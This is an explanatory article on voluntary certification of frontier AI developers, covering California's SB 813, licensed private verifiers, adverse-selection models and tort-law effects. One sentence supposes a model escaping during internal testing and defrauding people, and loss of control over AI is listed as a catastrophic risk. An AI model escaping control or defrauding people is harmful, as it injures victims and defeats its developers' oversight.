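# Voluntary Certification of Frontier AI Developers: Who Would Join and Who Would Stay Out

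## What is voluntary AI certification, and what schemes exist?

In voluntary AI certification, a company that develops artificial intelligence asks an outside body to check it against a stated standard and publicly confirm if it passes. No law requires the company to do this, but it expects something in return, such as more trust from customers or a stronger position in court if someone sues. Since 2025, legislators in several American states have worked on bills under which a government would approve the bodies that do the checking, and California and Connecticut have passed versions of the idea. Whether certification reduces risk depends heavily on which companies sign up. If the most careful companies joined and the most reckless stayed out, a scheme would mostly check conduct that needed little checking.

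### Developers, verifiers and certificates

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, so a company can drop out of the category just by falling behind. The paper includes companies that substantially extend another firm's model. It mostly sets aside open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because access and safeguards work differently for them.

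A verifier is the private body that does the checking. It may be a business or a nonprofit, with or without a government licence. Recent American bills call a verifier that a government has licensed or designated an independent verification organization, or IVO. A certificate is the verifier's statement that a developer, or one of its models, has met the standard. *AI Certification* (2021), a review of early programmes, describes the certificate's value as telling outsiders whether a company lives up to its principles, which they have no other way to know. According to the review, certification commonly fails in two ways. Companies may display the symbol without putting much of the standard into practice, or they may comply and the programme may still miss its goal.

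A company's own safety promise has no outside check. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and to follow it, but each developer writes its own framework. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an earlier draft of SB 53 would also have required a yearly independent audit. The legislature removed that requirement.

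Evaluations often involve outsiders, but they produce findings rather than a declaration that the company meets a standard. According to Brundage and colleagues, government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Such findings can become misleading within weeks as developers change the model, the filters around it and the tools it can use. A certificate can at least carry an expiry date, and the verifier can withdraw it.

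A mandatory audit may involve the same work as certification, but the company cannot refuse it. For example, SB 315, a bill that the Illinois legislature passed in 2026, would require annual outside audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups all these kinds of outside checking as third-party assessment. It cautions that evaluations which reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure remain very hard to build. This problem also makes certificates based on such evaluations less reliable, whether or not the company volunteered.

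### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, introduced the idea of a market in licensed verifiers to AI policy in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The fuller version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), starts from two problems. Governments lack the technical skill to turn broad aims into workable rules fast enough to keep up with AI. Handing the job to industry standards bodies gets around this, but it lets private actors settle questions of value that should be decided by people accountable to voters.

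Under their proposal, a government sets the outcome it wants, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators then compete to sell oversight to companies, using whatever methods they devise, including their own AI tools. To get a licence, a private regulator must show the government that its methods achieve the outcome, and the government continues to audit it afterwards. Companies compare the licensed regulators on cost and efficiency, choose one, and may switch later.

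Hadfield and Clark propose that governments require companies to buy regulatory services, so a company in a regulatory market can choose who checks it but cannot opt out of being checked. The voluntary schemes borrowed most of this design but dropped the requirement.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) names the regulatory-markets paper as one of its largest sources, but makes joining voluntary and offers developers legal protection in return. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who was then a fellow at the nonprofit Fathom, proposes that a legislature set up a commission to license private governance bodies. A developer that opted in would agree to meet the safety and security standards of the body it chose and to let that body audit it once a year. In exchange, it would get a safe harbour, or complete protection, against tort claims (civil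 suits for injury or damage) over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The victim of a fraud, for example, could sue the fraudster but not the certified company whose model the fraudster had used. Ball justifies this by analogy with older platform technologies such as the telephone, where nobody can sue the phone company over a swindler's calls.

The safe harbour does not cover a developer's own use of its models, so it would not protect the developer if a model escaped during internal testing and began defrauding people. Duties under statutes such as civil rights and consumer protection law also still apply. A developer loses the protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the private body can revoke it if the developer fails to comply.

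Ball expects a company's decision to join to depend on the size of the reward. A legislature could limit full protection to incidents below some threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. It could also replace the safe harbour with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proves otherwise. Ball concedes that a general presumption of this kind might be weak enough for some companies to stay out. That is acceptable in this design, because the scheme competes with ordinary liability and developers can choose whichever they prefer. It is less acceptable to anyone who worries mainly about developers that would choose ordinary liability to avoid being audited.

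Competition among verifiers is also a problem because companies may flock to the most lenient one. Ball proposes collective punishment as a safeguard but calls it a blunt instrument. Suppose companies A and B both use the laxest verifier in the market and B's model causes a disaster. The commission can revoke the verifier's licence, and A loses its protection along with B. A therefore has a reason to pick a stricter verifier. This works only if companies believe the commission would revoke a licence, and with so few frontier developers, a single revocation could strip protection from much of the industry.

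Fathom has done the most to bring the idea into state politics. In October 2025, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that it was looking for legislators to introduce certification bills in more states. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, written during a fight in Congress over freezing state AI laws, describes a fully voluntary scheme. A government sets goals for safety and risk, then authorises several IVOs to develop technical criteria. The IVOs are staffed by experts independent of both industry and government. Companies that pass get what Fathom calls a "gold standard" seal, and a state could add protection from tort claims.

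By June 2026 Fathom, the main sponsor of voluntary certification, no longer wanted it to be voluntary for all risks. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom still wants companies to opt in for harm to people and property, drawn by market advantage, legal clarity and access to insurance. But it now holds that the stakes are too high to leave participation optional for catastrophic risks, the dangers people most often associate with frontier models. These include cyberattacks, biological and other mass-casualty weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. Fathom also insists that the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard be three separate entities, and that IVOs examine the models with their own methods instead of confirming a company's paperwork.

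### California's SB 813

SB 813 was introduced on 21 February 2025 as a bill to make occupational therapists keep client records for ten years instead of seven. According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), State Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the entire text in March with an AI certification plan sponsored by Fathom. Under the plan, California's attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", an early name for IVOs, to certify AI models and applications.

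Under the first AI version of SB 813, a certificate in force at the time of an injury would have been a defence to any claim for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. It would have protected businesses using the software as well as the developer. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described this as "certain legal protections", while staff analysts for the state senate's judiciary committee called it "near total immunity". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a fleet operator that notices serious safety problems in certified driving software, sends the cars out anyway and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the operator or the developer.

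The analysts also had doubts about the verifiers, because bodies that compete for clients have a reason to lower their standards and the attorney general would have had little means of monitoring them. They also noted that Fathom thought only a handful of organisations, including itself, could qualify for designation.

Consumer lawyers opposed the bill because of the immunity. More surprisingly, the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet, whose members stood to gain from the bill, also opposed it. They objected to vague terms such as "heightened care" and to the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. Their opposition suggests that generous immunity alone does not win industry support, but it is weak evidence of how any one frontier developer would respond to such an offer, because trade associations also speak for many other companies.

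At the hearing on 29 April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had exercised due care. The amendments also limited the benefit to developers and specified that certificates would apply to particular models and applications, not to companies. The committee approved the bill by ten votes to none. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the 1 May text as containing these provisions.

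A later version dropped the presumption as well, made a new state commission responsible for designation and adopted the name IVO. By June 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was considering a text with two levels of standard. One would test whether a system met the minimum that state law already required. The other, which IVOs would apply, was for systems that went substantially beyond that minimum. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough to write standards for every industry that uses AI. The final amendments removed both the commission and the two levels.

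SB 813 became law in much altered form, although an August 2026 essay called it a failed bill. The state senate agreed to the last amendments on 30 August 2026 by 37 votes to none, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements for IVOs, the criteria for designating them and the procedures for suspending them. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. Developers do not have to engage an IVO or undergo an audit. The law does not include the presumption of reasonable care. A court may treat an audit as relevant to a lawsuit but is not bound by it.

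The law also provides for designating auditors but does not create a certificate. The audit it defines covers the internal controls, processes and systems that a company needs to comply with state law, which is much narrower than whether a model is safe. The agency must publish a notice that its criteria are not a state endorsement of any AI system. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the law as a voluntary and flexible framework, the first of its kind in the country, taking effect on 1 January. The law keeps little of the reward for developers that was in the 2025 text.

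In *Chapter 426*, the Virginia General Assembly ordered a study of IVOs, with a report due by 1 November 2026. Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May. As of early December 2026, no state had designated an IVO, so no frontier developer held a certificate from one. Any claim about which developers would seek one is a forecast that has to rely on economic theory and the record of comparable schemes.

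### Private schemes and assurance levels

Companies can already buy certification from the private sector. The best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It covers management systems, meaning whether an organisation has policies for its AI work, has assigned responsibility for them, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. Independent certification firms check all this and issue the certificate. In 2021, *AI Certification* found that existing programmes concentrated on systems, individuals and organisations but neglected the management of processes, which is roughly the gap that ISO/IEC 42001 fills. The certificate is evidence that a company runs an orderly process, but it does not establish that a particular model will refuse to help with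 a cyberattack.

AIUC-1, a newer standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, applies to AI agents. These are products that use a model to carry out tasks with some independence, such as answering customers or handling their accounts. Certification combines a review of the seller's safeguards with technical tests of the agent. A start-up can earn a certificate for an agent that runs on a frontier developer's model without the developer certifying anything.

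The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 grade the audit rather than the company. A higher level means that the auditors have more reason to be confident in their conclusion, which could in principle be that the company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Length of the audit | What the auditors can examine | What could still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, queried from outside, plus a small amount of internal information | Any deliberate concealment; systems the company has not disclosed |
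| 2, moderate | Several months or more | Key systems in more depth, safety documents, interviews with staff | Sophisticated fraud; problems in areas they did not sample |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision they wish to look into | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new techniques of evasion |

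When the proposal appeared, level 1 was about the best that outside assessors of frontier AI had achieved. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI, and want the few leading developers to reach level 2 soon. They thought the top two levels were not yet achievable, and guessed that both could be achieved in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

They also argue that, under any of these schemes, an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead about the company. A developer keeps many models at once, including internal research versions and special builds for particular customers. Its flagship product may have excellent safeguards while another model, which no outsider has seen, is much riskier. They therefore propose auditing the whole company. Ball also chose to certify companies, partly because models change too fast. The 2025 text of SB 813,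 after its first amendments, instead provided for certifying individual models and applications. Under that kind of rule, a developer could truthfully advertise a certificate even if the verifier had not seen most of its work, so people reading a list of "certified developers" would learn little unless they knew what each had submitted.

### Adverse selection

Adverse selection occurs when the terms of an offer attract the wrong people, or put off those it is most meant to reach, because the people deciding whether to accept know more about themselves than the one making the offer does. For example, a car insurer might offer a discount to any driver who agrees to fit a box that records speed and braking. Careful drivers accept, but drivers who speed tend to refuse, so the insurer collects data mainly on the drivers who worried it least.

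For AI certification, the equivalent is that risky developers stay out. A company with weak safeguards expects to fail, to spend heavily to pass, or to have an auditor discover things it would prefer to keep private. A company with strong safeguards has already paid for most of what the standard requires. Certificates would then be accurate, but the developers that most needed checking would not take part. Brundage and colleagues similarly worry that when only some companies accept audits, the responsible ones bear the cost and the public remains exposed to the companies with the weakest safeguards.

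Adverse selection can also run the other way, with risky developers joining for the badge. If the insurer gave the discount merely for fitting the box and never looked at the recordings, reckless drivers would be the most eager to sign up, because they pay the highest premiums. A certificate that is easy to get and carries a large reward similarly attracts developers with poor safety records, which have more lawsuits to fear and worse reputations to repair. The first AI version of SB 813 came close to this combination, offering near-total immunity through lightly supervised verifiers that would have competed for clients.

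A related problem exists before any certification takes place. Careful developers spend more on safety, but less careful ones can make similar claims at lower cost, and buyers who cannot tell them apart have no reason to pay the careful ones more. Brundage and colleagues call this adverse selection too, and they see credible audits as the solution because audits would let buyers identify the careful developers.

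The two patterns of joining need different remedies. Tougher checks would deter a risky developer that wants only the badge, but they would also give a risky developer that is already outside another reason to stay there. There are also so few frontier developers that a single absence could leave out much of the risk the scheme was meant to cover, whereas an insurer with a million customers can lose some bad drivers and still learn a lot about driving.

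## When does it pay a developer to join?

A company will normally join a voluntary scheme if it expects to come out ahead. Whether risky developers stay out or rush in therefore depends on how the costs and benefits fall on different firms. Economists call the rule for joining a participation condition, and a simple version for certification is:

B + λD ≥ a + k · max(0, s − q)

The left side is what the firm gains in a year by joining. B is the commercial benefit, such as contracts the firm would otherwise lose. D is its expected liability, meaning the average amount it pays in damages, settlements and legal fees. λ (lambda) is the share of D that joining removes, from 0 if the certificate makes no difference in court to 1 if it gives complete immunity.

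The right side is the cost of joining. The fixed part, a, covers the verifier's fees, staff time and the risk of showing secrets to outsiders. The rest is the cost of raising the firm's present level of care, q, to the standard, s, at k per point. A firm already above the standard pays only the fixed part, however far above it is.

Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, suggest where the gains might come from in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*. A bill in Ohio would give verified developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, and insurers could charge them less. Both work through λ. Governments and large companies could also refuse to buy from unverified developers, which would raise B. But B could be close to zero. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which favours certification, concedes that buyers may not care enough for a certificate to change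 anyone's behaviour. It responds that labels in other industries mattered once market and policy conditions gave them force.

Whether joining pays matters only because developers can refuse. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, keeps participation mandatory, as they proposed, so a company could refuse only by giving up the market. *Delegation Rights* (2026) comes closer to the voluntary case by modeling makers of AI agents that can win protected access to online platforms by getting certified. They get certified if it pays at least as well as their best uncertified option. A firm does the minimum that passes if the standard demands more than it would have chosen for itself and exceeding the standard brings no further reward.

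### Three invented firms

Suppose a certificate brings any developer $36 million a year in extra business. Joining costs a fixed $5 million, plus $10 million for each point by which the developer raises its level of care, and the standard is a level of 7. All the figures are invented, and those below are in millions of dollars a year, except the levels of care.

| | Careful firm | Middling firm | Riskiest firm |
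|---|---|---|---|
| Present level of care (q) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Expected liability bill (D) | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Benefit of joining, no liability shield | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Benefit of joining, shield removes 60% of the bill | 42 | 54 | 84 |
| Cost of joining if the verifier really checks | 5 | 25 | 55 |
| Cost of joining if the verifier checks only paperwork | 50 | 50 | 50 |

When the verifier really checks and the certificate carries no weight in court, joining is worth 36 a year to each firm. It costs the careful firm 5 and the middling firm 25, so both join. The riskiest firm would have to raise its care by five points, which brings its cost to 55. It would lose 19 a year by joining, so it stays out. California's SB 813 as enacted is close to this case, since an audit does not bind the court.

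All three firms join if a liability shield removes 60% of their liability costs. The shield is worth 6 to the careful firm and 48 to the riskiest, which has the most to lose from lawsuits. The riskiest firm has to improve from 2 to 7 to join. A much weaker shield would have been enough, since the riskiest firm joins once λ reaches about 0.24. Some of the money the firms save would otherwise have gone to injured people.

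Now suppose the verifier reads policy documents but never tests whether firms follow them. Preparing the documents costs every firm 50, and no firm has to improve its safeguards. With the same 60% shield, the careful firm would pay 50 for a benefit of 42, so it leaves, while the two riskier firms join. The certificate now goes only to the developers with the worst safeguards and gives them protection from lawsuits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than people, and this would be an example.

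Even complete immunity would not bring the careful firm back, because it would raise the firm's benefit only to 46, less than the 50 that the paperwork costs. Without any protection, no firm would join, since none would pay 50 for a benefit of 36. If the paperwork cost 5 instead of 50, all three firms would join, and buyers would learn nothing about any of them from the certificate.

Certification can therefore appeal more to careful firms or to risky ones. A real check makes joining more expensive for careless firms, while a liability shield makes it more valuable to firms that expect to be sued. In the example, the riskiest firm's liability bill is 70 higher than the careful firm's, and a real check costs it 50 more. It therefore gains more from joining than the careful firm does when 70λ exceeds 50, or λ is above about 0.71. This need not be a problem if the check is real, because the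 firm has to meet the standard to get the shield. A paperwork check costs every firm the same, so any shield gives riskier firms more reason to join.

### Lemons and signals

Both patterns have a well-known precedent in economics. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) asked what happens when sellers of used cars know which ones are bad and buyers do not. In one version of the model, the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does. With full information, every car should sell. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, who will not pay 1 for it. If the price drops to 0.75, owners of cars worth more than that withdraw them, and the average falls again. The same problem arises at any positive price,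 so nobody trades.

Brundage and colleagues hope audits would solve this problem for AI, and it is the usual reason for expecting B to be positive. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, licensing and certification among the institutions that ease it. A brand helps because a disappointed buyer can punish the seller by not coming back. The best-known AI developers already have strong brands, so a certificate might add less for them than for a company few buyers have heard of.

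Akerlof also used the model to explain why Americans over 65 had trouble buying health insurance. When an insurer raises its price, the healthier customers drop out first, because they know they are less likely to need the cover. Those who remain cost more to insure. The paperwork scheme is much like an insurance policy with a premium of 50, which suits only firms with large liability bills.

It could also deteriorate in the same way. Once customers notice the careful firm has left, they value the badge less. If B falls below 32, the middling firm leaves too. If B falls below 2, even the riskiest firm leaves, because the shield, worth 48 to it, and the badge together no longer cover the cost.

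A certificate sorts firms correctly only if it meets a condition from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and employers cannot tell them apart. Education does not make anyone more productive, but the better workers need half as much effort to get it. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If the effort of reaching that level outweighs the extra 1 in pay for the less productive workers but not for the better ones, only the better workers will reach it. Employers can then use education to tell the two groups apart.

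A certificate separates careful AI developers from careless ones only if it costs the careful ones less and the reward falls between the two costs. With a real check and no shield from lawsuits, any commercial benefit of at least 25 but less than 55 would bring in the first two firms and leave out the riskiest. A shield gives the careless firm a larger reward, so its extra cost must then exceed its extra relief from lawsuits.

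Meeting a properly checked standard may make a developer safer, whereas education in Spence's model does not make workers more productive. If B were 60, all three firms would join, and the certificate would no longer show which had been careful beforehand. But all of them would be at 7 or above, which is presumably what a legislature wants. A careful developer might be less pleased, because it had hoped to pay for a certificate that its competitors could not get. A scheme that separates firms well leaves the riskiest one uncertified, so its designers have to decide whether they mainly want to inform buyers or to make developers safer.

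### A test on website seals

Trust seals for websites offer some evidence that strictness affects who joins. TRUSTe, the best-known seller of these seals in the early 2000s, relied mostly on websites' own accounts of their practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared TRUSTe's members with about half a million other popular sites. He used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software entered a new email address in each web form, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware.

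Of the 924 TRUSTe sites in the sample, 5.4% were untrustworthy by these measures, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any member to change anything in response.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when an early version of the study appeared, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both sides could be right, because TRUSTe's rules for the seal covered privacy and did not restrict spyware or the amount of email a site sent. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argued that users took the seal as a sign of general good conduct. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could similarly mislead people if they took it to mean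 that a company's models were safe.

BBBOnLine, a competing seal, examined applicants in more detail, and only 3 of its 287 sites (about 1%) were untrustworthy. The theory predicts this for a stricter scheme, but with so few sites the difference from uncertified ones was not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, certified sites were estimated to be untrustworthy more often than uncertified ones, though this difference was not significant either. The study is therefore good evidence that a lax seal can attract untrustworthy members, but only weak evidence that a strict one attracts trustworthy ones. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applications, issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the programme to newcomers.

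TRUSTe also suggests a correction to the three-firm example. If all sites gained equally from a cheap, lax certificate, good and bad sites should be equally likely to join. TRUSTe's members were worse than average, so the seal may have been worth more to sites that people had reason to distrust. B could likewise differ between AI developers and be largest for a company that has just had a scandal.

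### What the formula leaves out

In the example, the firm with the weakest safeguards also has the biggest liability bill. But in frontier AI, the developer with the most capable model may be the most careful and still pose the greatest danger, because its model could do more harm if the safeguards failed. Spence noted that a signal can track one ability and not another. Likewise, a certificate can show that a developer is careful without showing that it is low-risk.

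What a developer pays in liability also depends only loosely on how careless it was. Ball points out that people tend to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, a Chinese start-up's AI agent that ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business had used Manus in a way that hurt someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, however little it was to blame.

If the careful firm in the example instead had a liability bill of 80, because it is rich and widely used, it would join even the paperwork scheme. A reckless start-up with a care level of 2 might have so few assets that its expected liability bill is only 10. If the verifier really checks, joining would cost the start-up 55 and bring a benefit of only 46, even with complete immunity, so it would stay out. Liability protection is therefore a weak incentive for careless companies with few assets.

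Adverse selection also requires firms to know more about themselves than outsiders do. Someone selling a used car has driven it, but a developer may not know how well its safeguards would withstand a determined attacker. Edelman cites research that found no link between the insurance newly qualified drivers in France chose and the claims they later made. These drivers have had little chance to learn how well they drive. If developers are equally unsure of themselves, selection should be weaker in both directions.

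Uncertainty discourages careful firms in particular from joining. If a developer thinks its level of care is about 8 but could equally well be 6 or 10, its expected cost of joining doubles from 5 to 10, because it would have to pay to fix a shortfall but would gain nothing from a surplus. An overconfident firm may apply and then drop out. A developer at 2 that believes it is at 6 applies expecting to pay 15. By the time the audit reveals its actual level, it has spent 5 and would need another 50 to pass, so without a shield it withdraws.

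During an audit, the verifier may write down facts that an injured person's lawyer would like to see. A company that learned of a fault from an audit and released the model anyway is likely to look worse in court than one that never knew. For a firm that applies and fails, λ could even be negative. This discourages the firms with the most faults to find. With a shield that removes 30% of its bill, the riskiest firm would gain 60 and pay 55, so it would join. If it feared that the audit would add 15 to its legal costs, it would stay out.

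Some points of improvement probably also cost more than others. *Delegation Rights* allows compliance to get steadily more expensive as a firm does more of it, which seems realistic, since companies tend to make the easy fixes first. Suppose the five points from 2 to 7 cost 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 instead of 10 each. The riskiest firm still pays 50 for all five, but the middling firm needs the two most expensive. Its total cost rises from 25 to 34, so it is barely willing to join without a shield.

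Finally, each firm's choice depends on what its rivals do. An audit can delay a release, and in a race the delay hurts most if competitors are not waiting too. Suppose each rival that stays out adds 15 to a member's costs, and there is no shield. The careful firm would join even if it were the only one, because its cost would be 35 and its benefit 36. The middling firm would join if both of the others did, but the riskiest firm stays out. That raises the middling firm's cost to 40, so it stays out as well. With only a few frontier developers, rivals' choices could matter more than any firm's own costs. Rivals can also affect λ, because under Ball's proposal a firm may lose its protection when another client of the same verifier causes a disaster.

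### Joining to forestall regulation

A developer may also join because it fears legislation if no developers do. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains how voluntary action can prevent a law. Getting a law passed takes citizens time and money. If companies make some of the improvement on their own, the rest may not be worth that effort, so the companies end up doing less than the law would have required. The paper also found that American firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew, though it measured that threat only roughly, by membership of conservation groups.

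Firms have some reason to think the tactic works. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments in which voters, activists and government officials became less inclined to seek strict environmental rules after learning of fairly modest voluntary programmes. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. Nobody knows whether people would react the same way to AI certification, where the feared harms are less familiar. Hadfield and Freedman accept that self-regulation can weaken support for binding rules. They say their proposal differs from self-regulation because the government would license the verifiers, but voters might not notice that difference.

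In the three-firm example, suppose the riskiest firm expects joining to save it 20 a year in the cost of future laws. Its benefit rises from 36 to 56, just above its cost of 55, and it joins without any liability shield. Joining for this reason makes sense only if the voluntary standard is milder than the law the firm hopes to avoid, so companies that do it will push for an easy standard. TRUSTe's history is a warning. According to Edelman, its founders were trustworthy companies that preferred private certification to the privacy rules the Federal Trade Commission was threatening, and sites with more controversial practices joined later.

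If certification heads off a law, the firms that stayed out also escape it, without the expense of joining, so each developer has a reason to free-ride. Dawson and Segerson, in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that faces a pollution tax unless it meets a target voluntarily. In their model, each firm is tempted to leave the work to the others, but some still join because the agreement would otherwise fail. The motive to join may be stronger in frontier AI, where a single large developer's refusal could convince legislators that the voluntary approach has failed. The firms that had already joined would therefore have good reason to press that developer to join.

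Some companies may join in the hope of gentler treatment under existing laws. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, studied the 33/50 programme, in which American regulators invited firms to cut pollution voluntarily. They found evidence that regulators scrutinised members less and that firms joined partly because they expected this. An AI developer could hope for something similar only where a regulator has enough power over it to make leniency valuable.

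These motives are stronger for frontier developers who believe the threat. Senator McNerney's office described SB 813 as a response to a federal government that is "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks. Developers who agree with that description have little reason to join a scheme in order to head off a federal law. State laws are a more immediate concern, since the Illinois legislature approved mandatory audits in 2026. A certificate from a California verifier would not excuse a developer from those audits unless Illinois chose to accept it.

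## Does certification help a developer accused of negligence?

In the three-firm example, a certificate that cut the riskiest firm's liability bill by about a quarter was enough to make it join. How much a real certificate would cut depends on the courts, and no American court has yet considered a certificate from an IVO. The most likely claim against an AI developer is negligence, the usual ground for suing someone whose carelessness caused an injury.

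The person suing must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, breached it by taking less than reasonable care, and so caused them actual harm. A certificate is mostly relevant to breach, and does little to show that something else caused the injury.

Certification may also do little against claims that don't depend on carelessness. Ball recounts how American courts in the mid-twentieth century began to apply strict liability to products, making manufacturers pay however careful they had been. If a court treated an AI model as a product, proof that the developer had been careful could matter much less.

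### How courts judge reasonable care

One test for negligence is the Hand formula, which comes from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Under it, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a developer could add a filter for $2 million a year, and the filter would cut the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 1% to 0.2%. The filter would prevent $4 million of expected harm a year, so omitting it would be negligent. If it cut the chance only to 0.7%, it would prevent $1.5 million a year, and the developer could reasonably omit it.

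Nobody knows these probabilities for a frontier model, so lawyers are likely to argue about what other companies do. Hand had written the best-known opinion on that subject 15 years earlier. Two barges sank in a storm, and the cargo owners sued the owners of the tugs towing them. According to H2O's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a casebook summary named after one of the tugs, the cargo owners argued that the tugs should have carried radios to pick up storm warnings. They offered evidence that the captains would have turned back if they had heard the forecast.

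The defendants lost even though they had done what nearly everyone in the business did. Only one tug company supplied its boats with radios. Whitney, in *Economics 319*, reproduces the part of the opinion where Hand observes that a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a summary of the law that judges often follow, sets out the modern rules. Following an industry's customs, including standards that private bodies publish, is evidence that a company took reasonable care, and departing from them is evidence that it was negligent, but a jury can find otherwise in either case.

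With safety statutes, a violation counts for more than compliance does. Anyone who breaks a statute without an excuse, and so causes the kind of accident it was meant to prevent, is automatically negligent towards the people it was meant to protect (negligence per se). Compliance is only evidence in the defendant's favour. According to *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, critics of the tort system wanted compliance to count for more, at least in claims over defective products, but the Institute's drafters declined to give it more weight. The subject is still contested, and *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (Geistfeld, 2014) reports that many scholars consider the doctrines connecting statutes to tort law muddled.

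Under these rules, a developer could show a jury an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without any new law. The Consumer Attorneys of California used this point to oppose SB 813 in 2025, in comments that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted. They wrote that a company that met good standards set by a verifier could argue in court that it had taken reasonable care, and that injured people should be free to challenge poor standards.

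### What a statute can add

A legislature can leave a certificate's weight to the ordinary rules or set it by statute. The possible effects, from weakest to strongest, are as follows.

| Legal effect | What happens in a lawsuit | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| None | The court ignores the certificate | Connecticut's pilot, when the state sues |
| Admissible evidence | The jury weighs the certificate with everything else | SB 813 as enacted; Connecticut's pilot, when an injured person sues |
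| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes reasonable care until the injured person produces evidence against it | SB 813 as amended in May 2025; Ball's weaker option |
| Affirmative defence | The developer wins if it proves certain facts, even if it was careless | SB 813 in March 2025; Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity law |
| Immunity | The injured person has no claim | Ball's safe harbour for misuse by others |

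Labels such as "affirmative defence" and "safe harbour" are only a rough guide to how much protection a developer gets. An affirmative defence is stronger when the facts it requires are easier to prove. The defence in the March 2025 text of SB 813 required little more than proof of a certificate, so it came close to immunity. Ball's safe harbour is one of the stronger protections, but it applies only to misuse by others.

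A rebuttable presumption is probably weaker than it sounds. The injured person already has to prove carelessness, so a court in effect starts by assuming the developer was careful. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the May 2025 text, any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption could overcome it. An injured person with enough evidence to win the case would usually have enough to do that. The presumption would matter most where the evidence was thin, and the developer would probably have won many of those cases anyway. The committee's staff also expected the presumption to complicate some trials, with each extra day costing about $10,500 in court staff.

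The effects also differ in how early they can end a case. Ball notes that the vast majority of tort cases are dismissed or settled before trial. Immunity can get a claim dismissed before the expensive stages begin. Evidence of an audit mostly helps a developer negotiate a cheaper settlement, and the developer still has to pay its lawyers in the meantime.

California ended up near the weak end. Section 8898.4(b) of the enacted law, which GovBuddy reproduces, applies when someone claims that a defendant's development, modification or use of AI caused harm. If an audit followed a standard "identified" under the law, the fact that it took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer therefore doesn't have to argue that the jury should hear about the audit. But the wording refers only to the audit having taken place, so an injured person could presumably use the same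 provision to introduce an audit that went badly.

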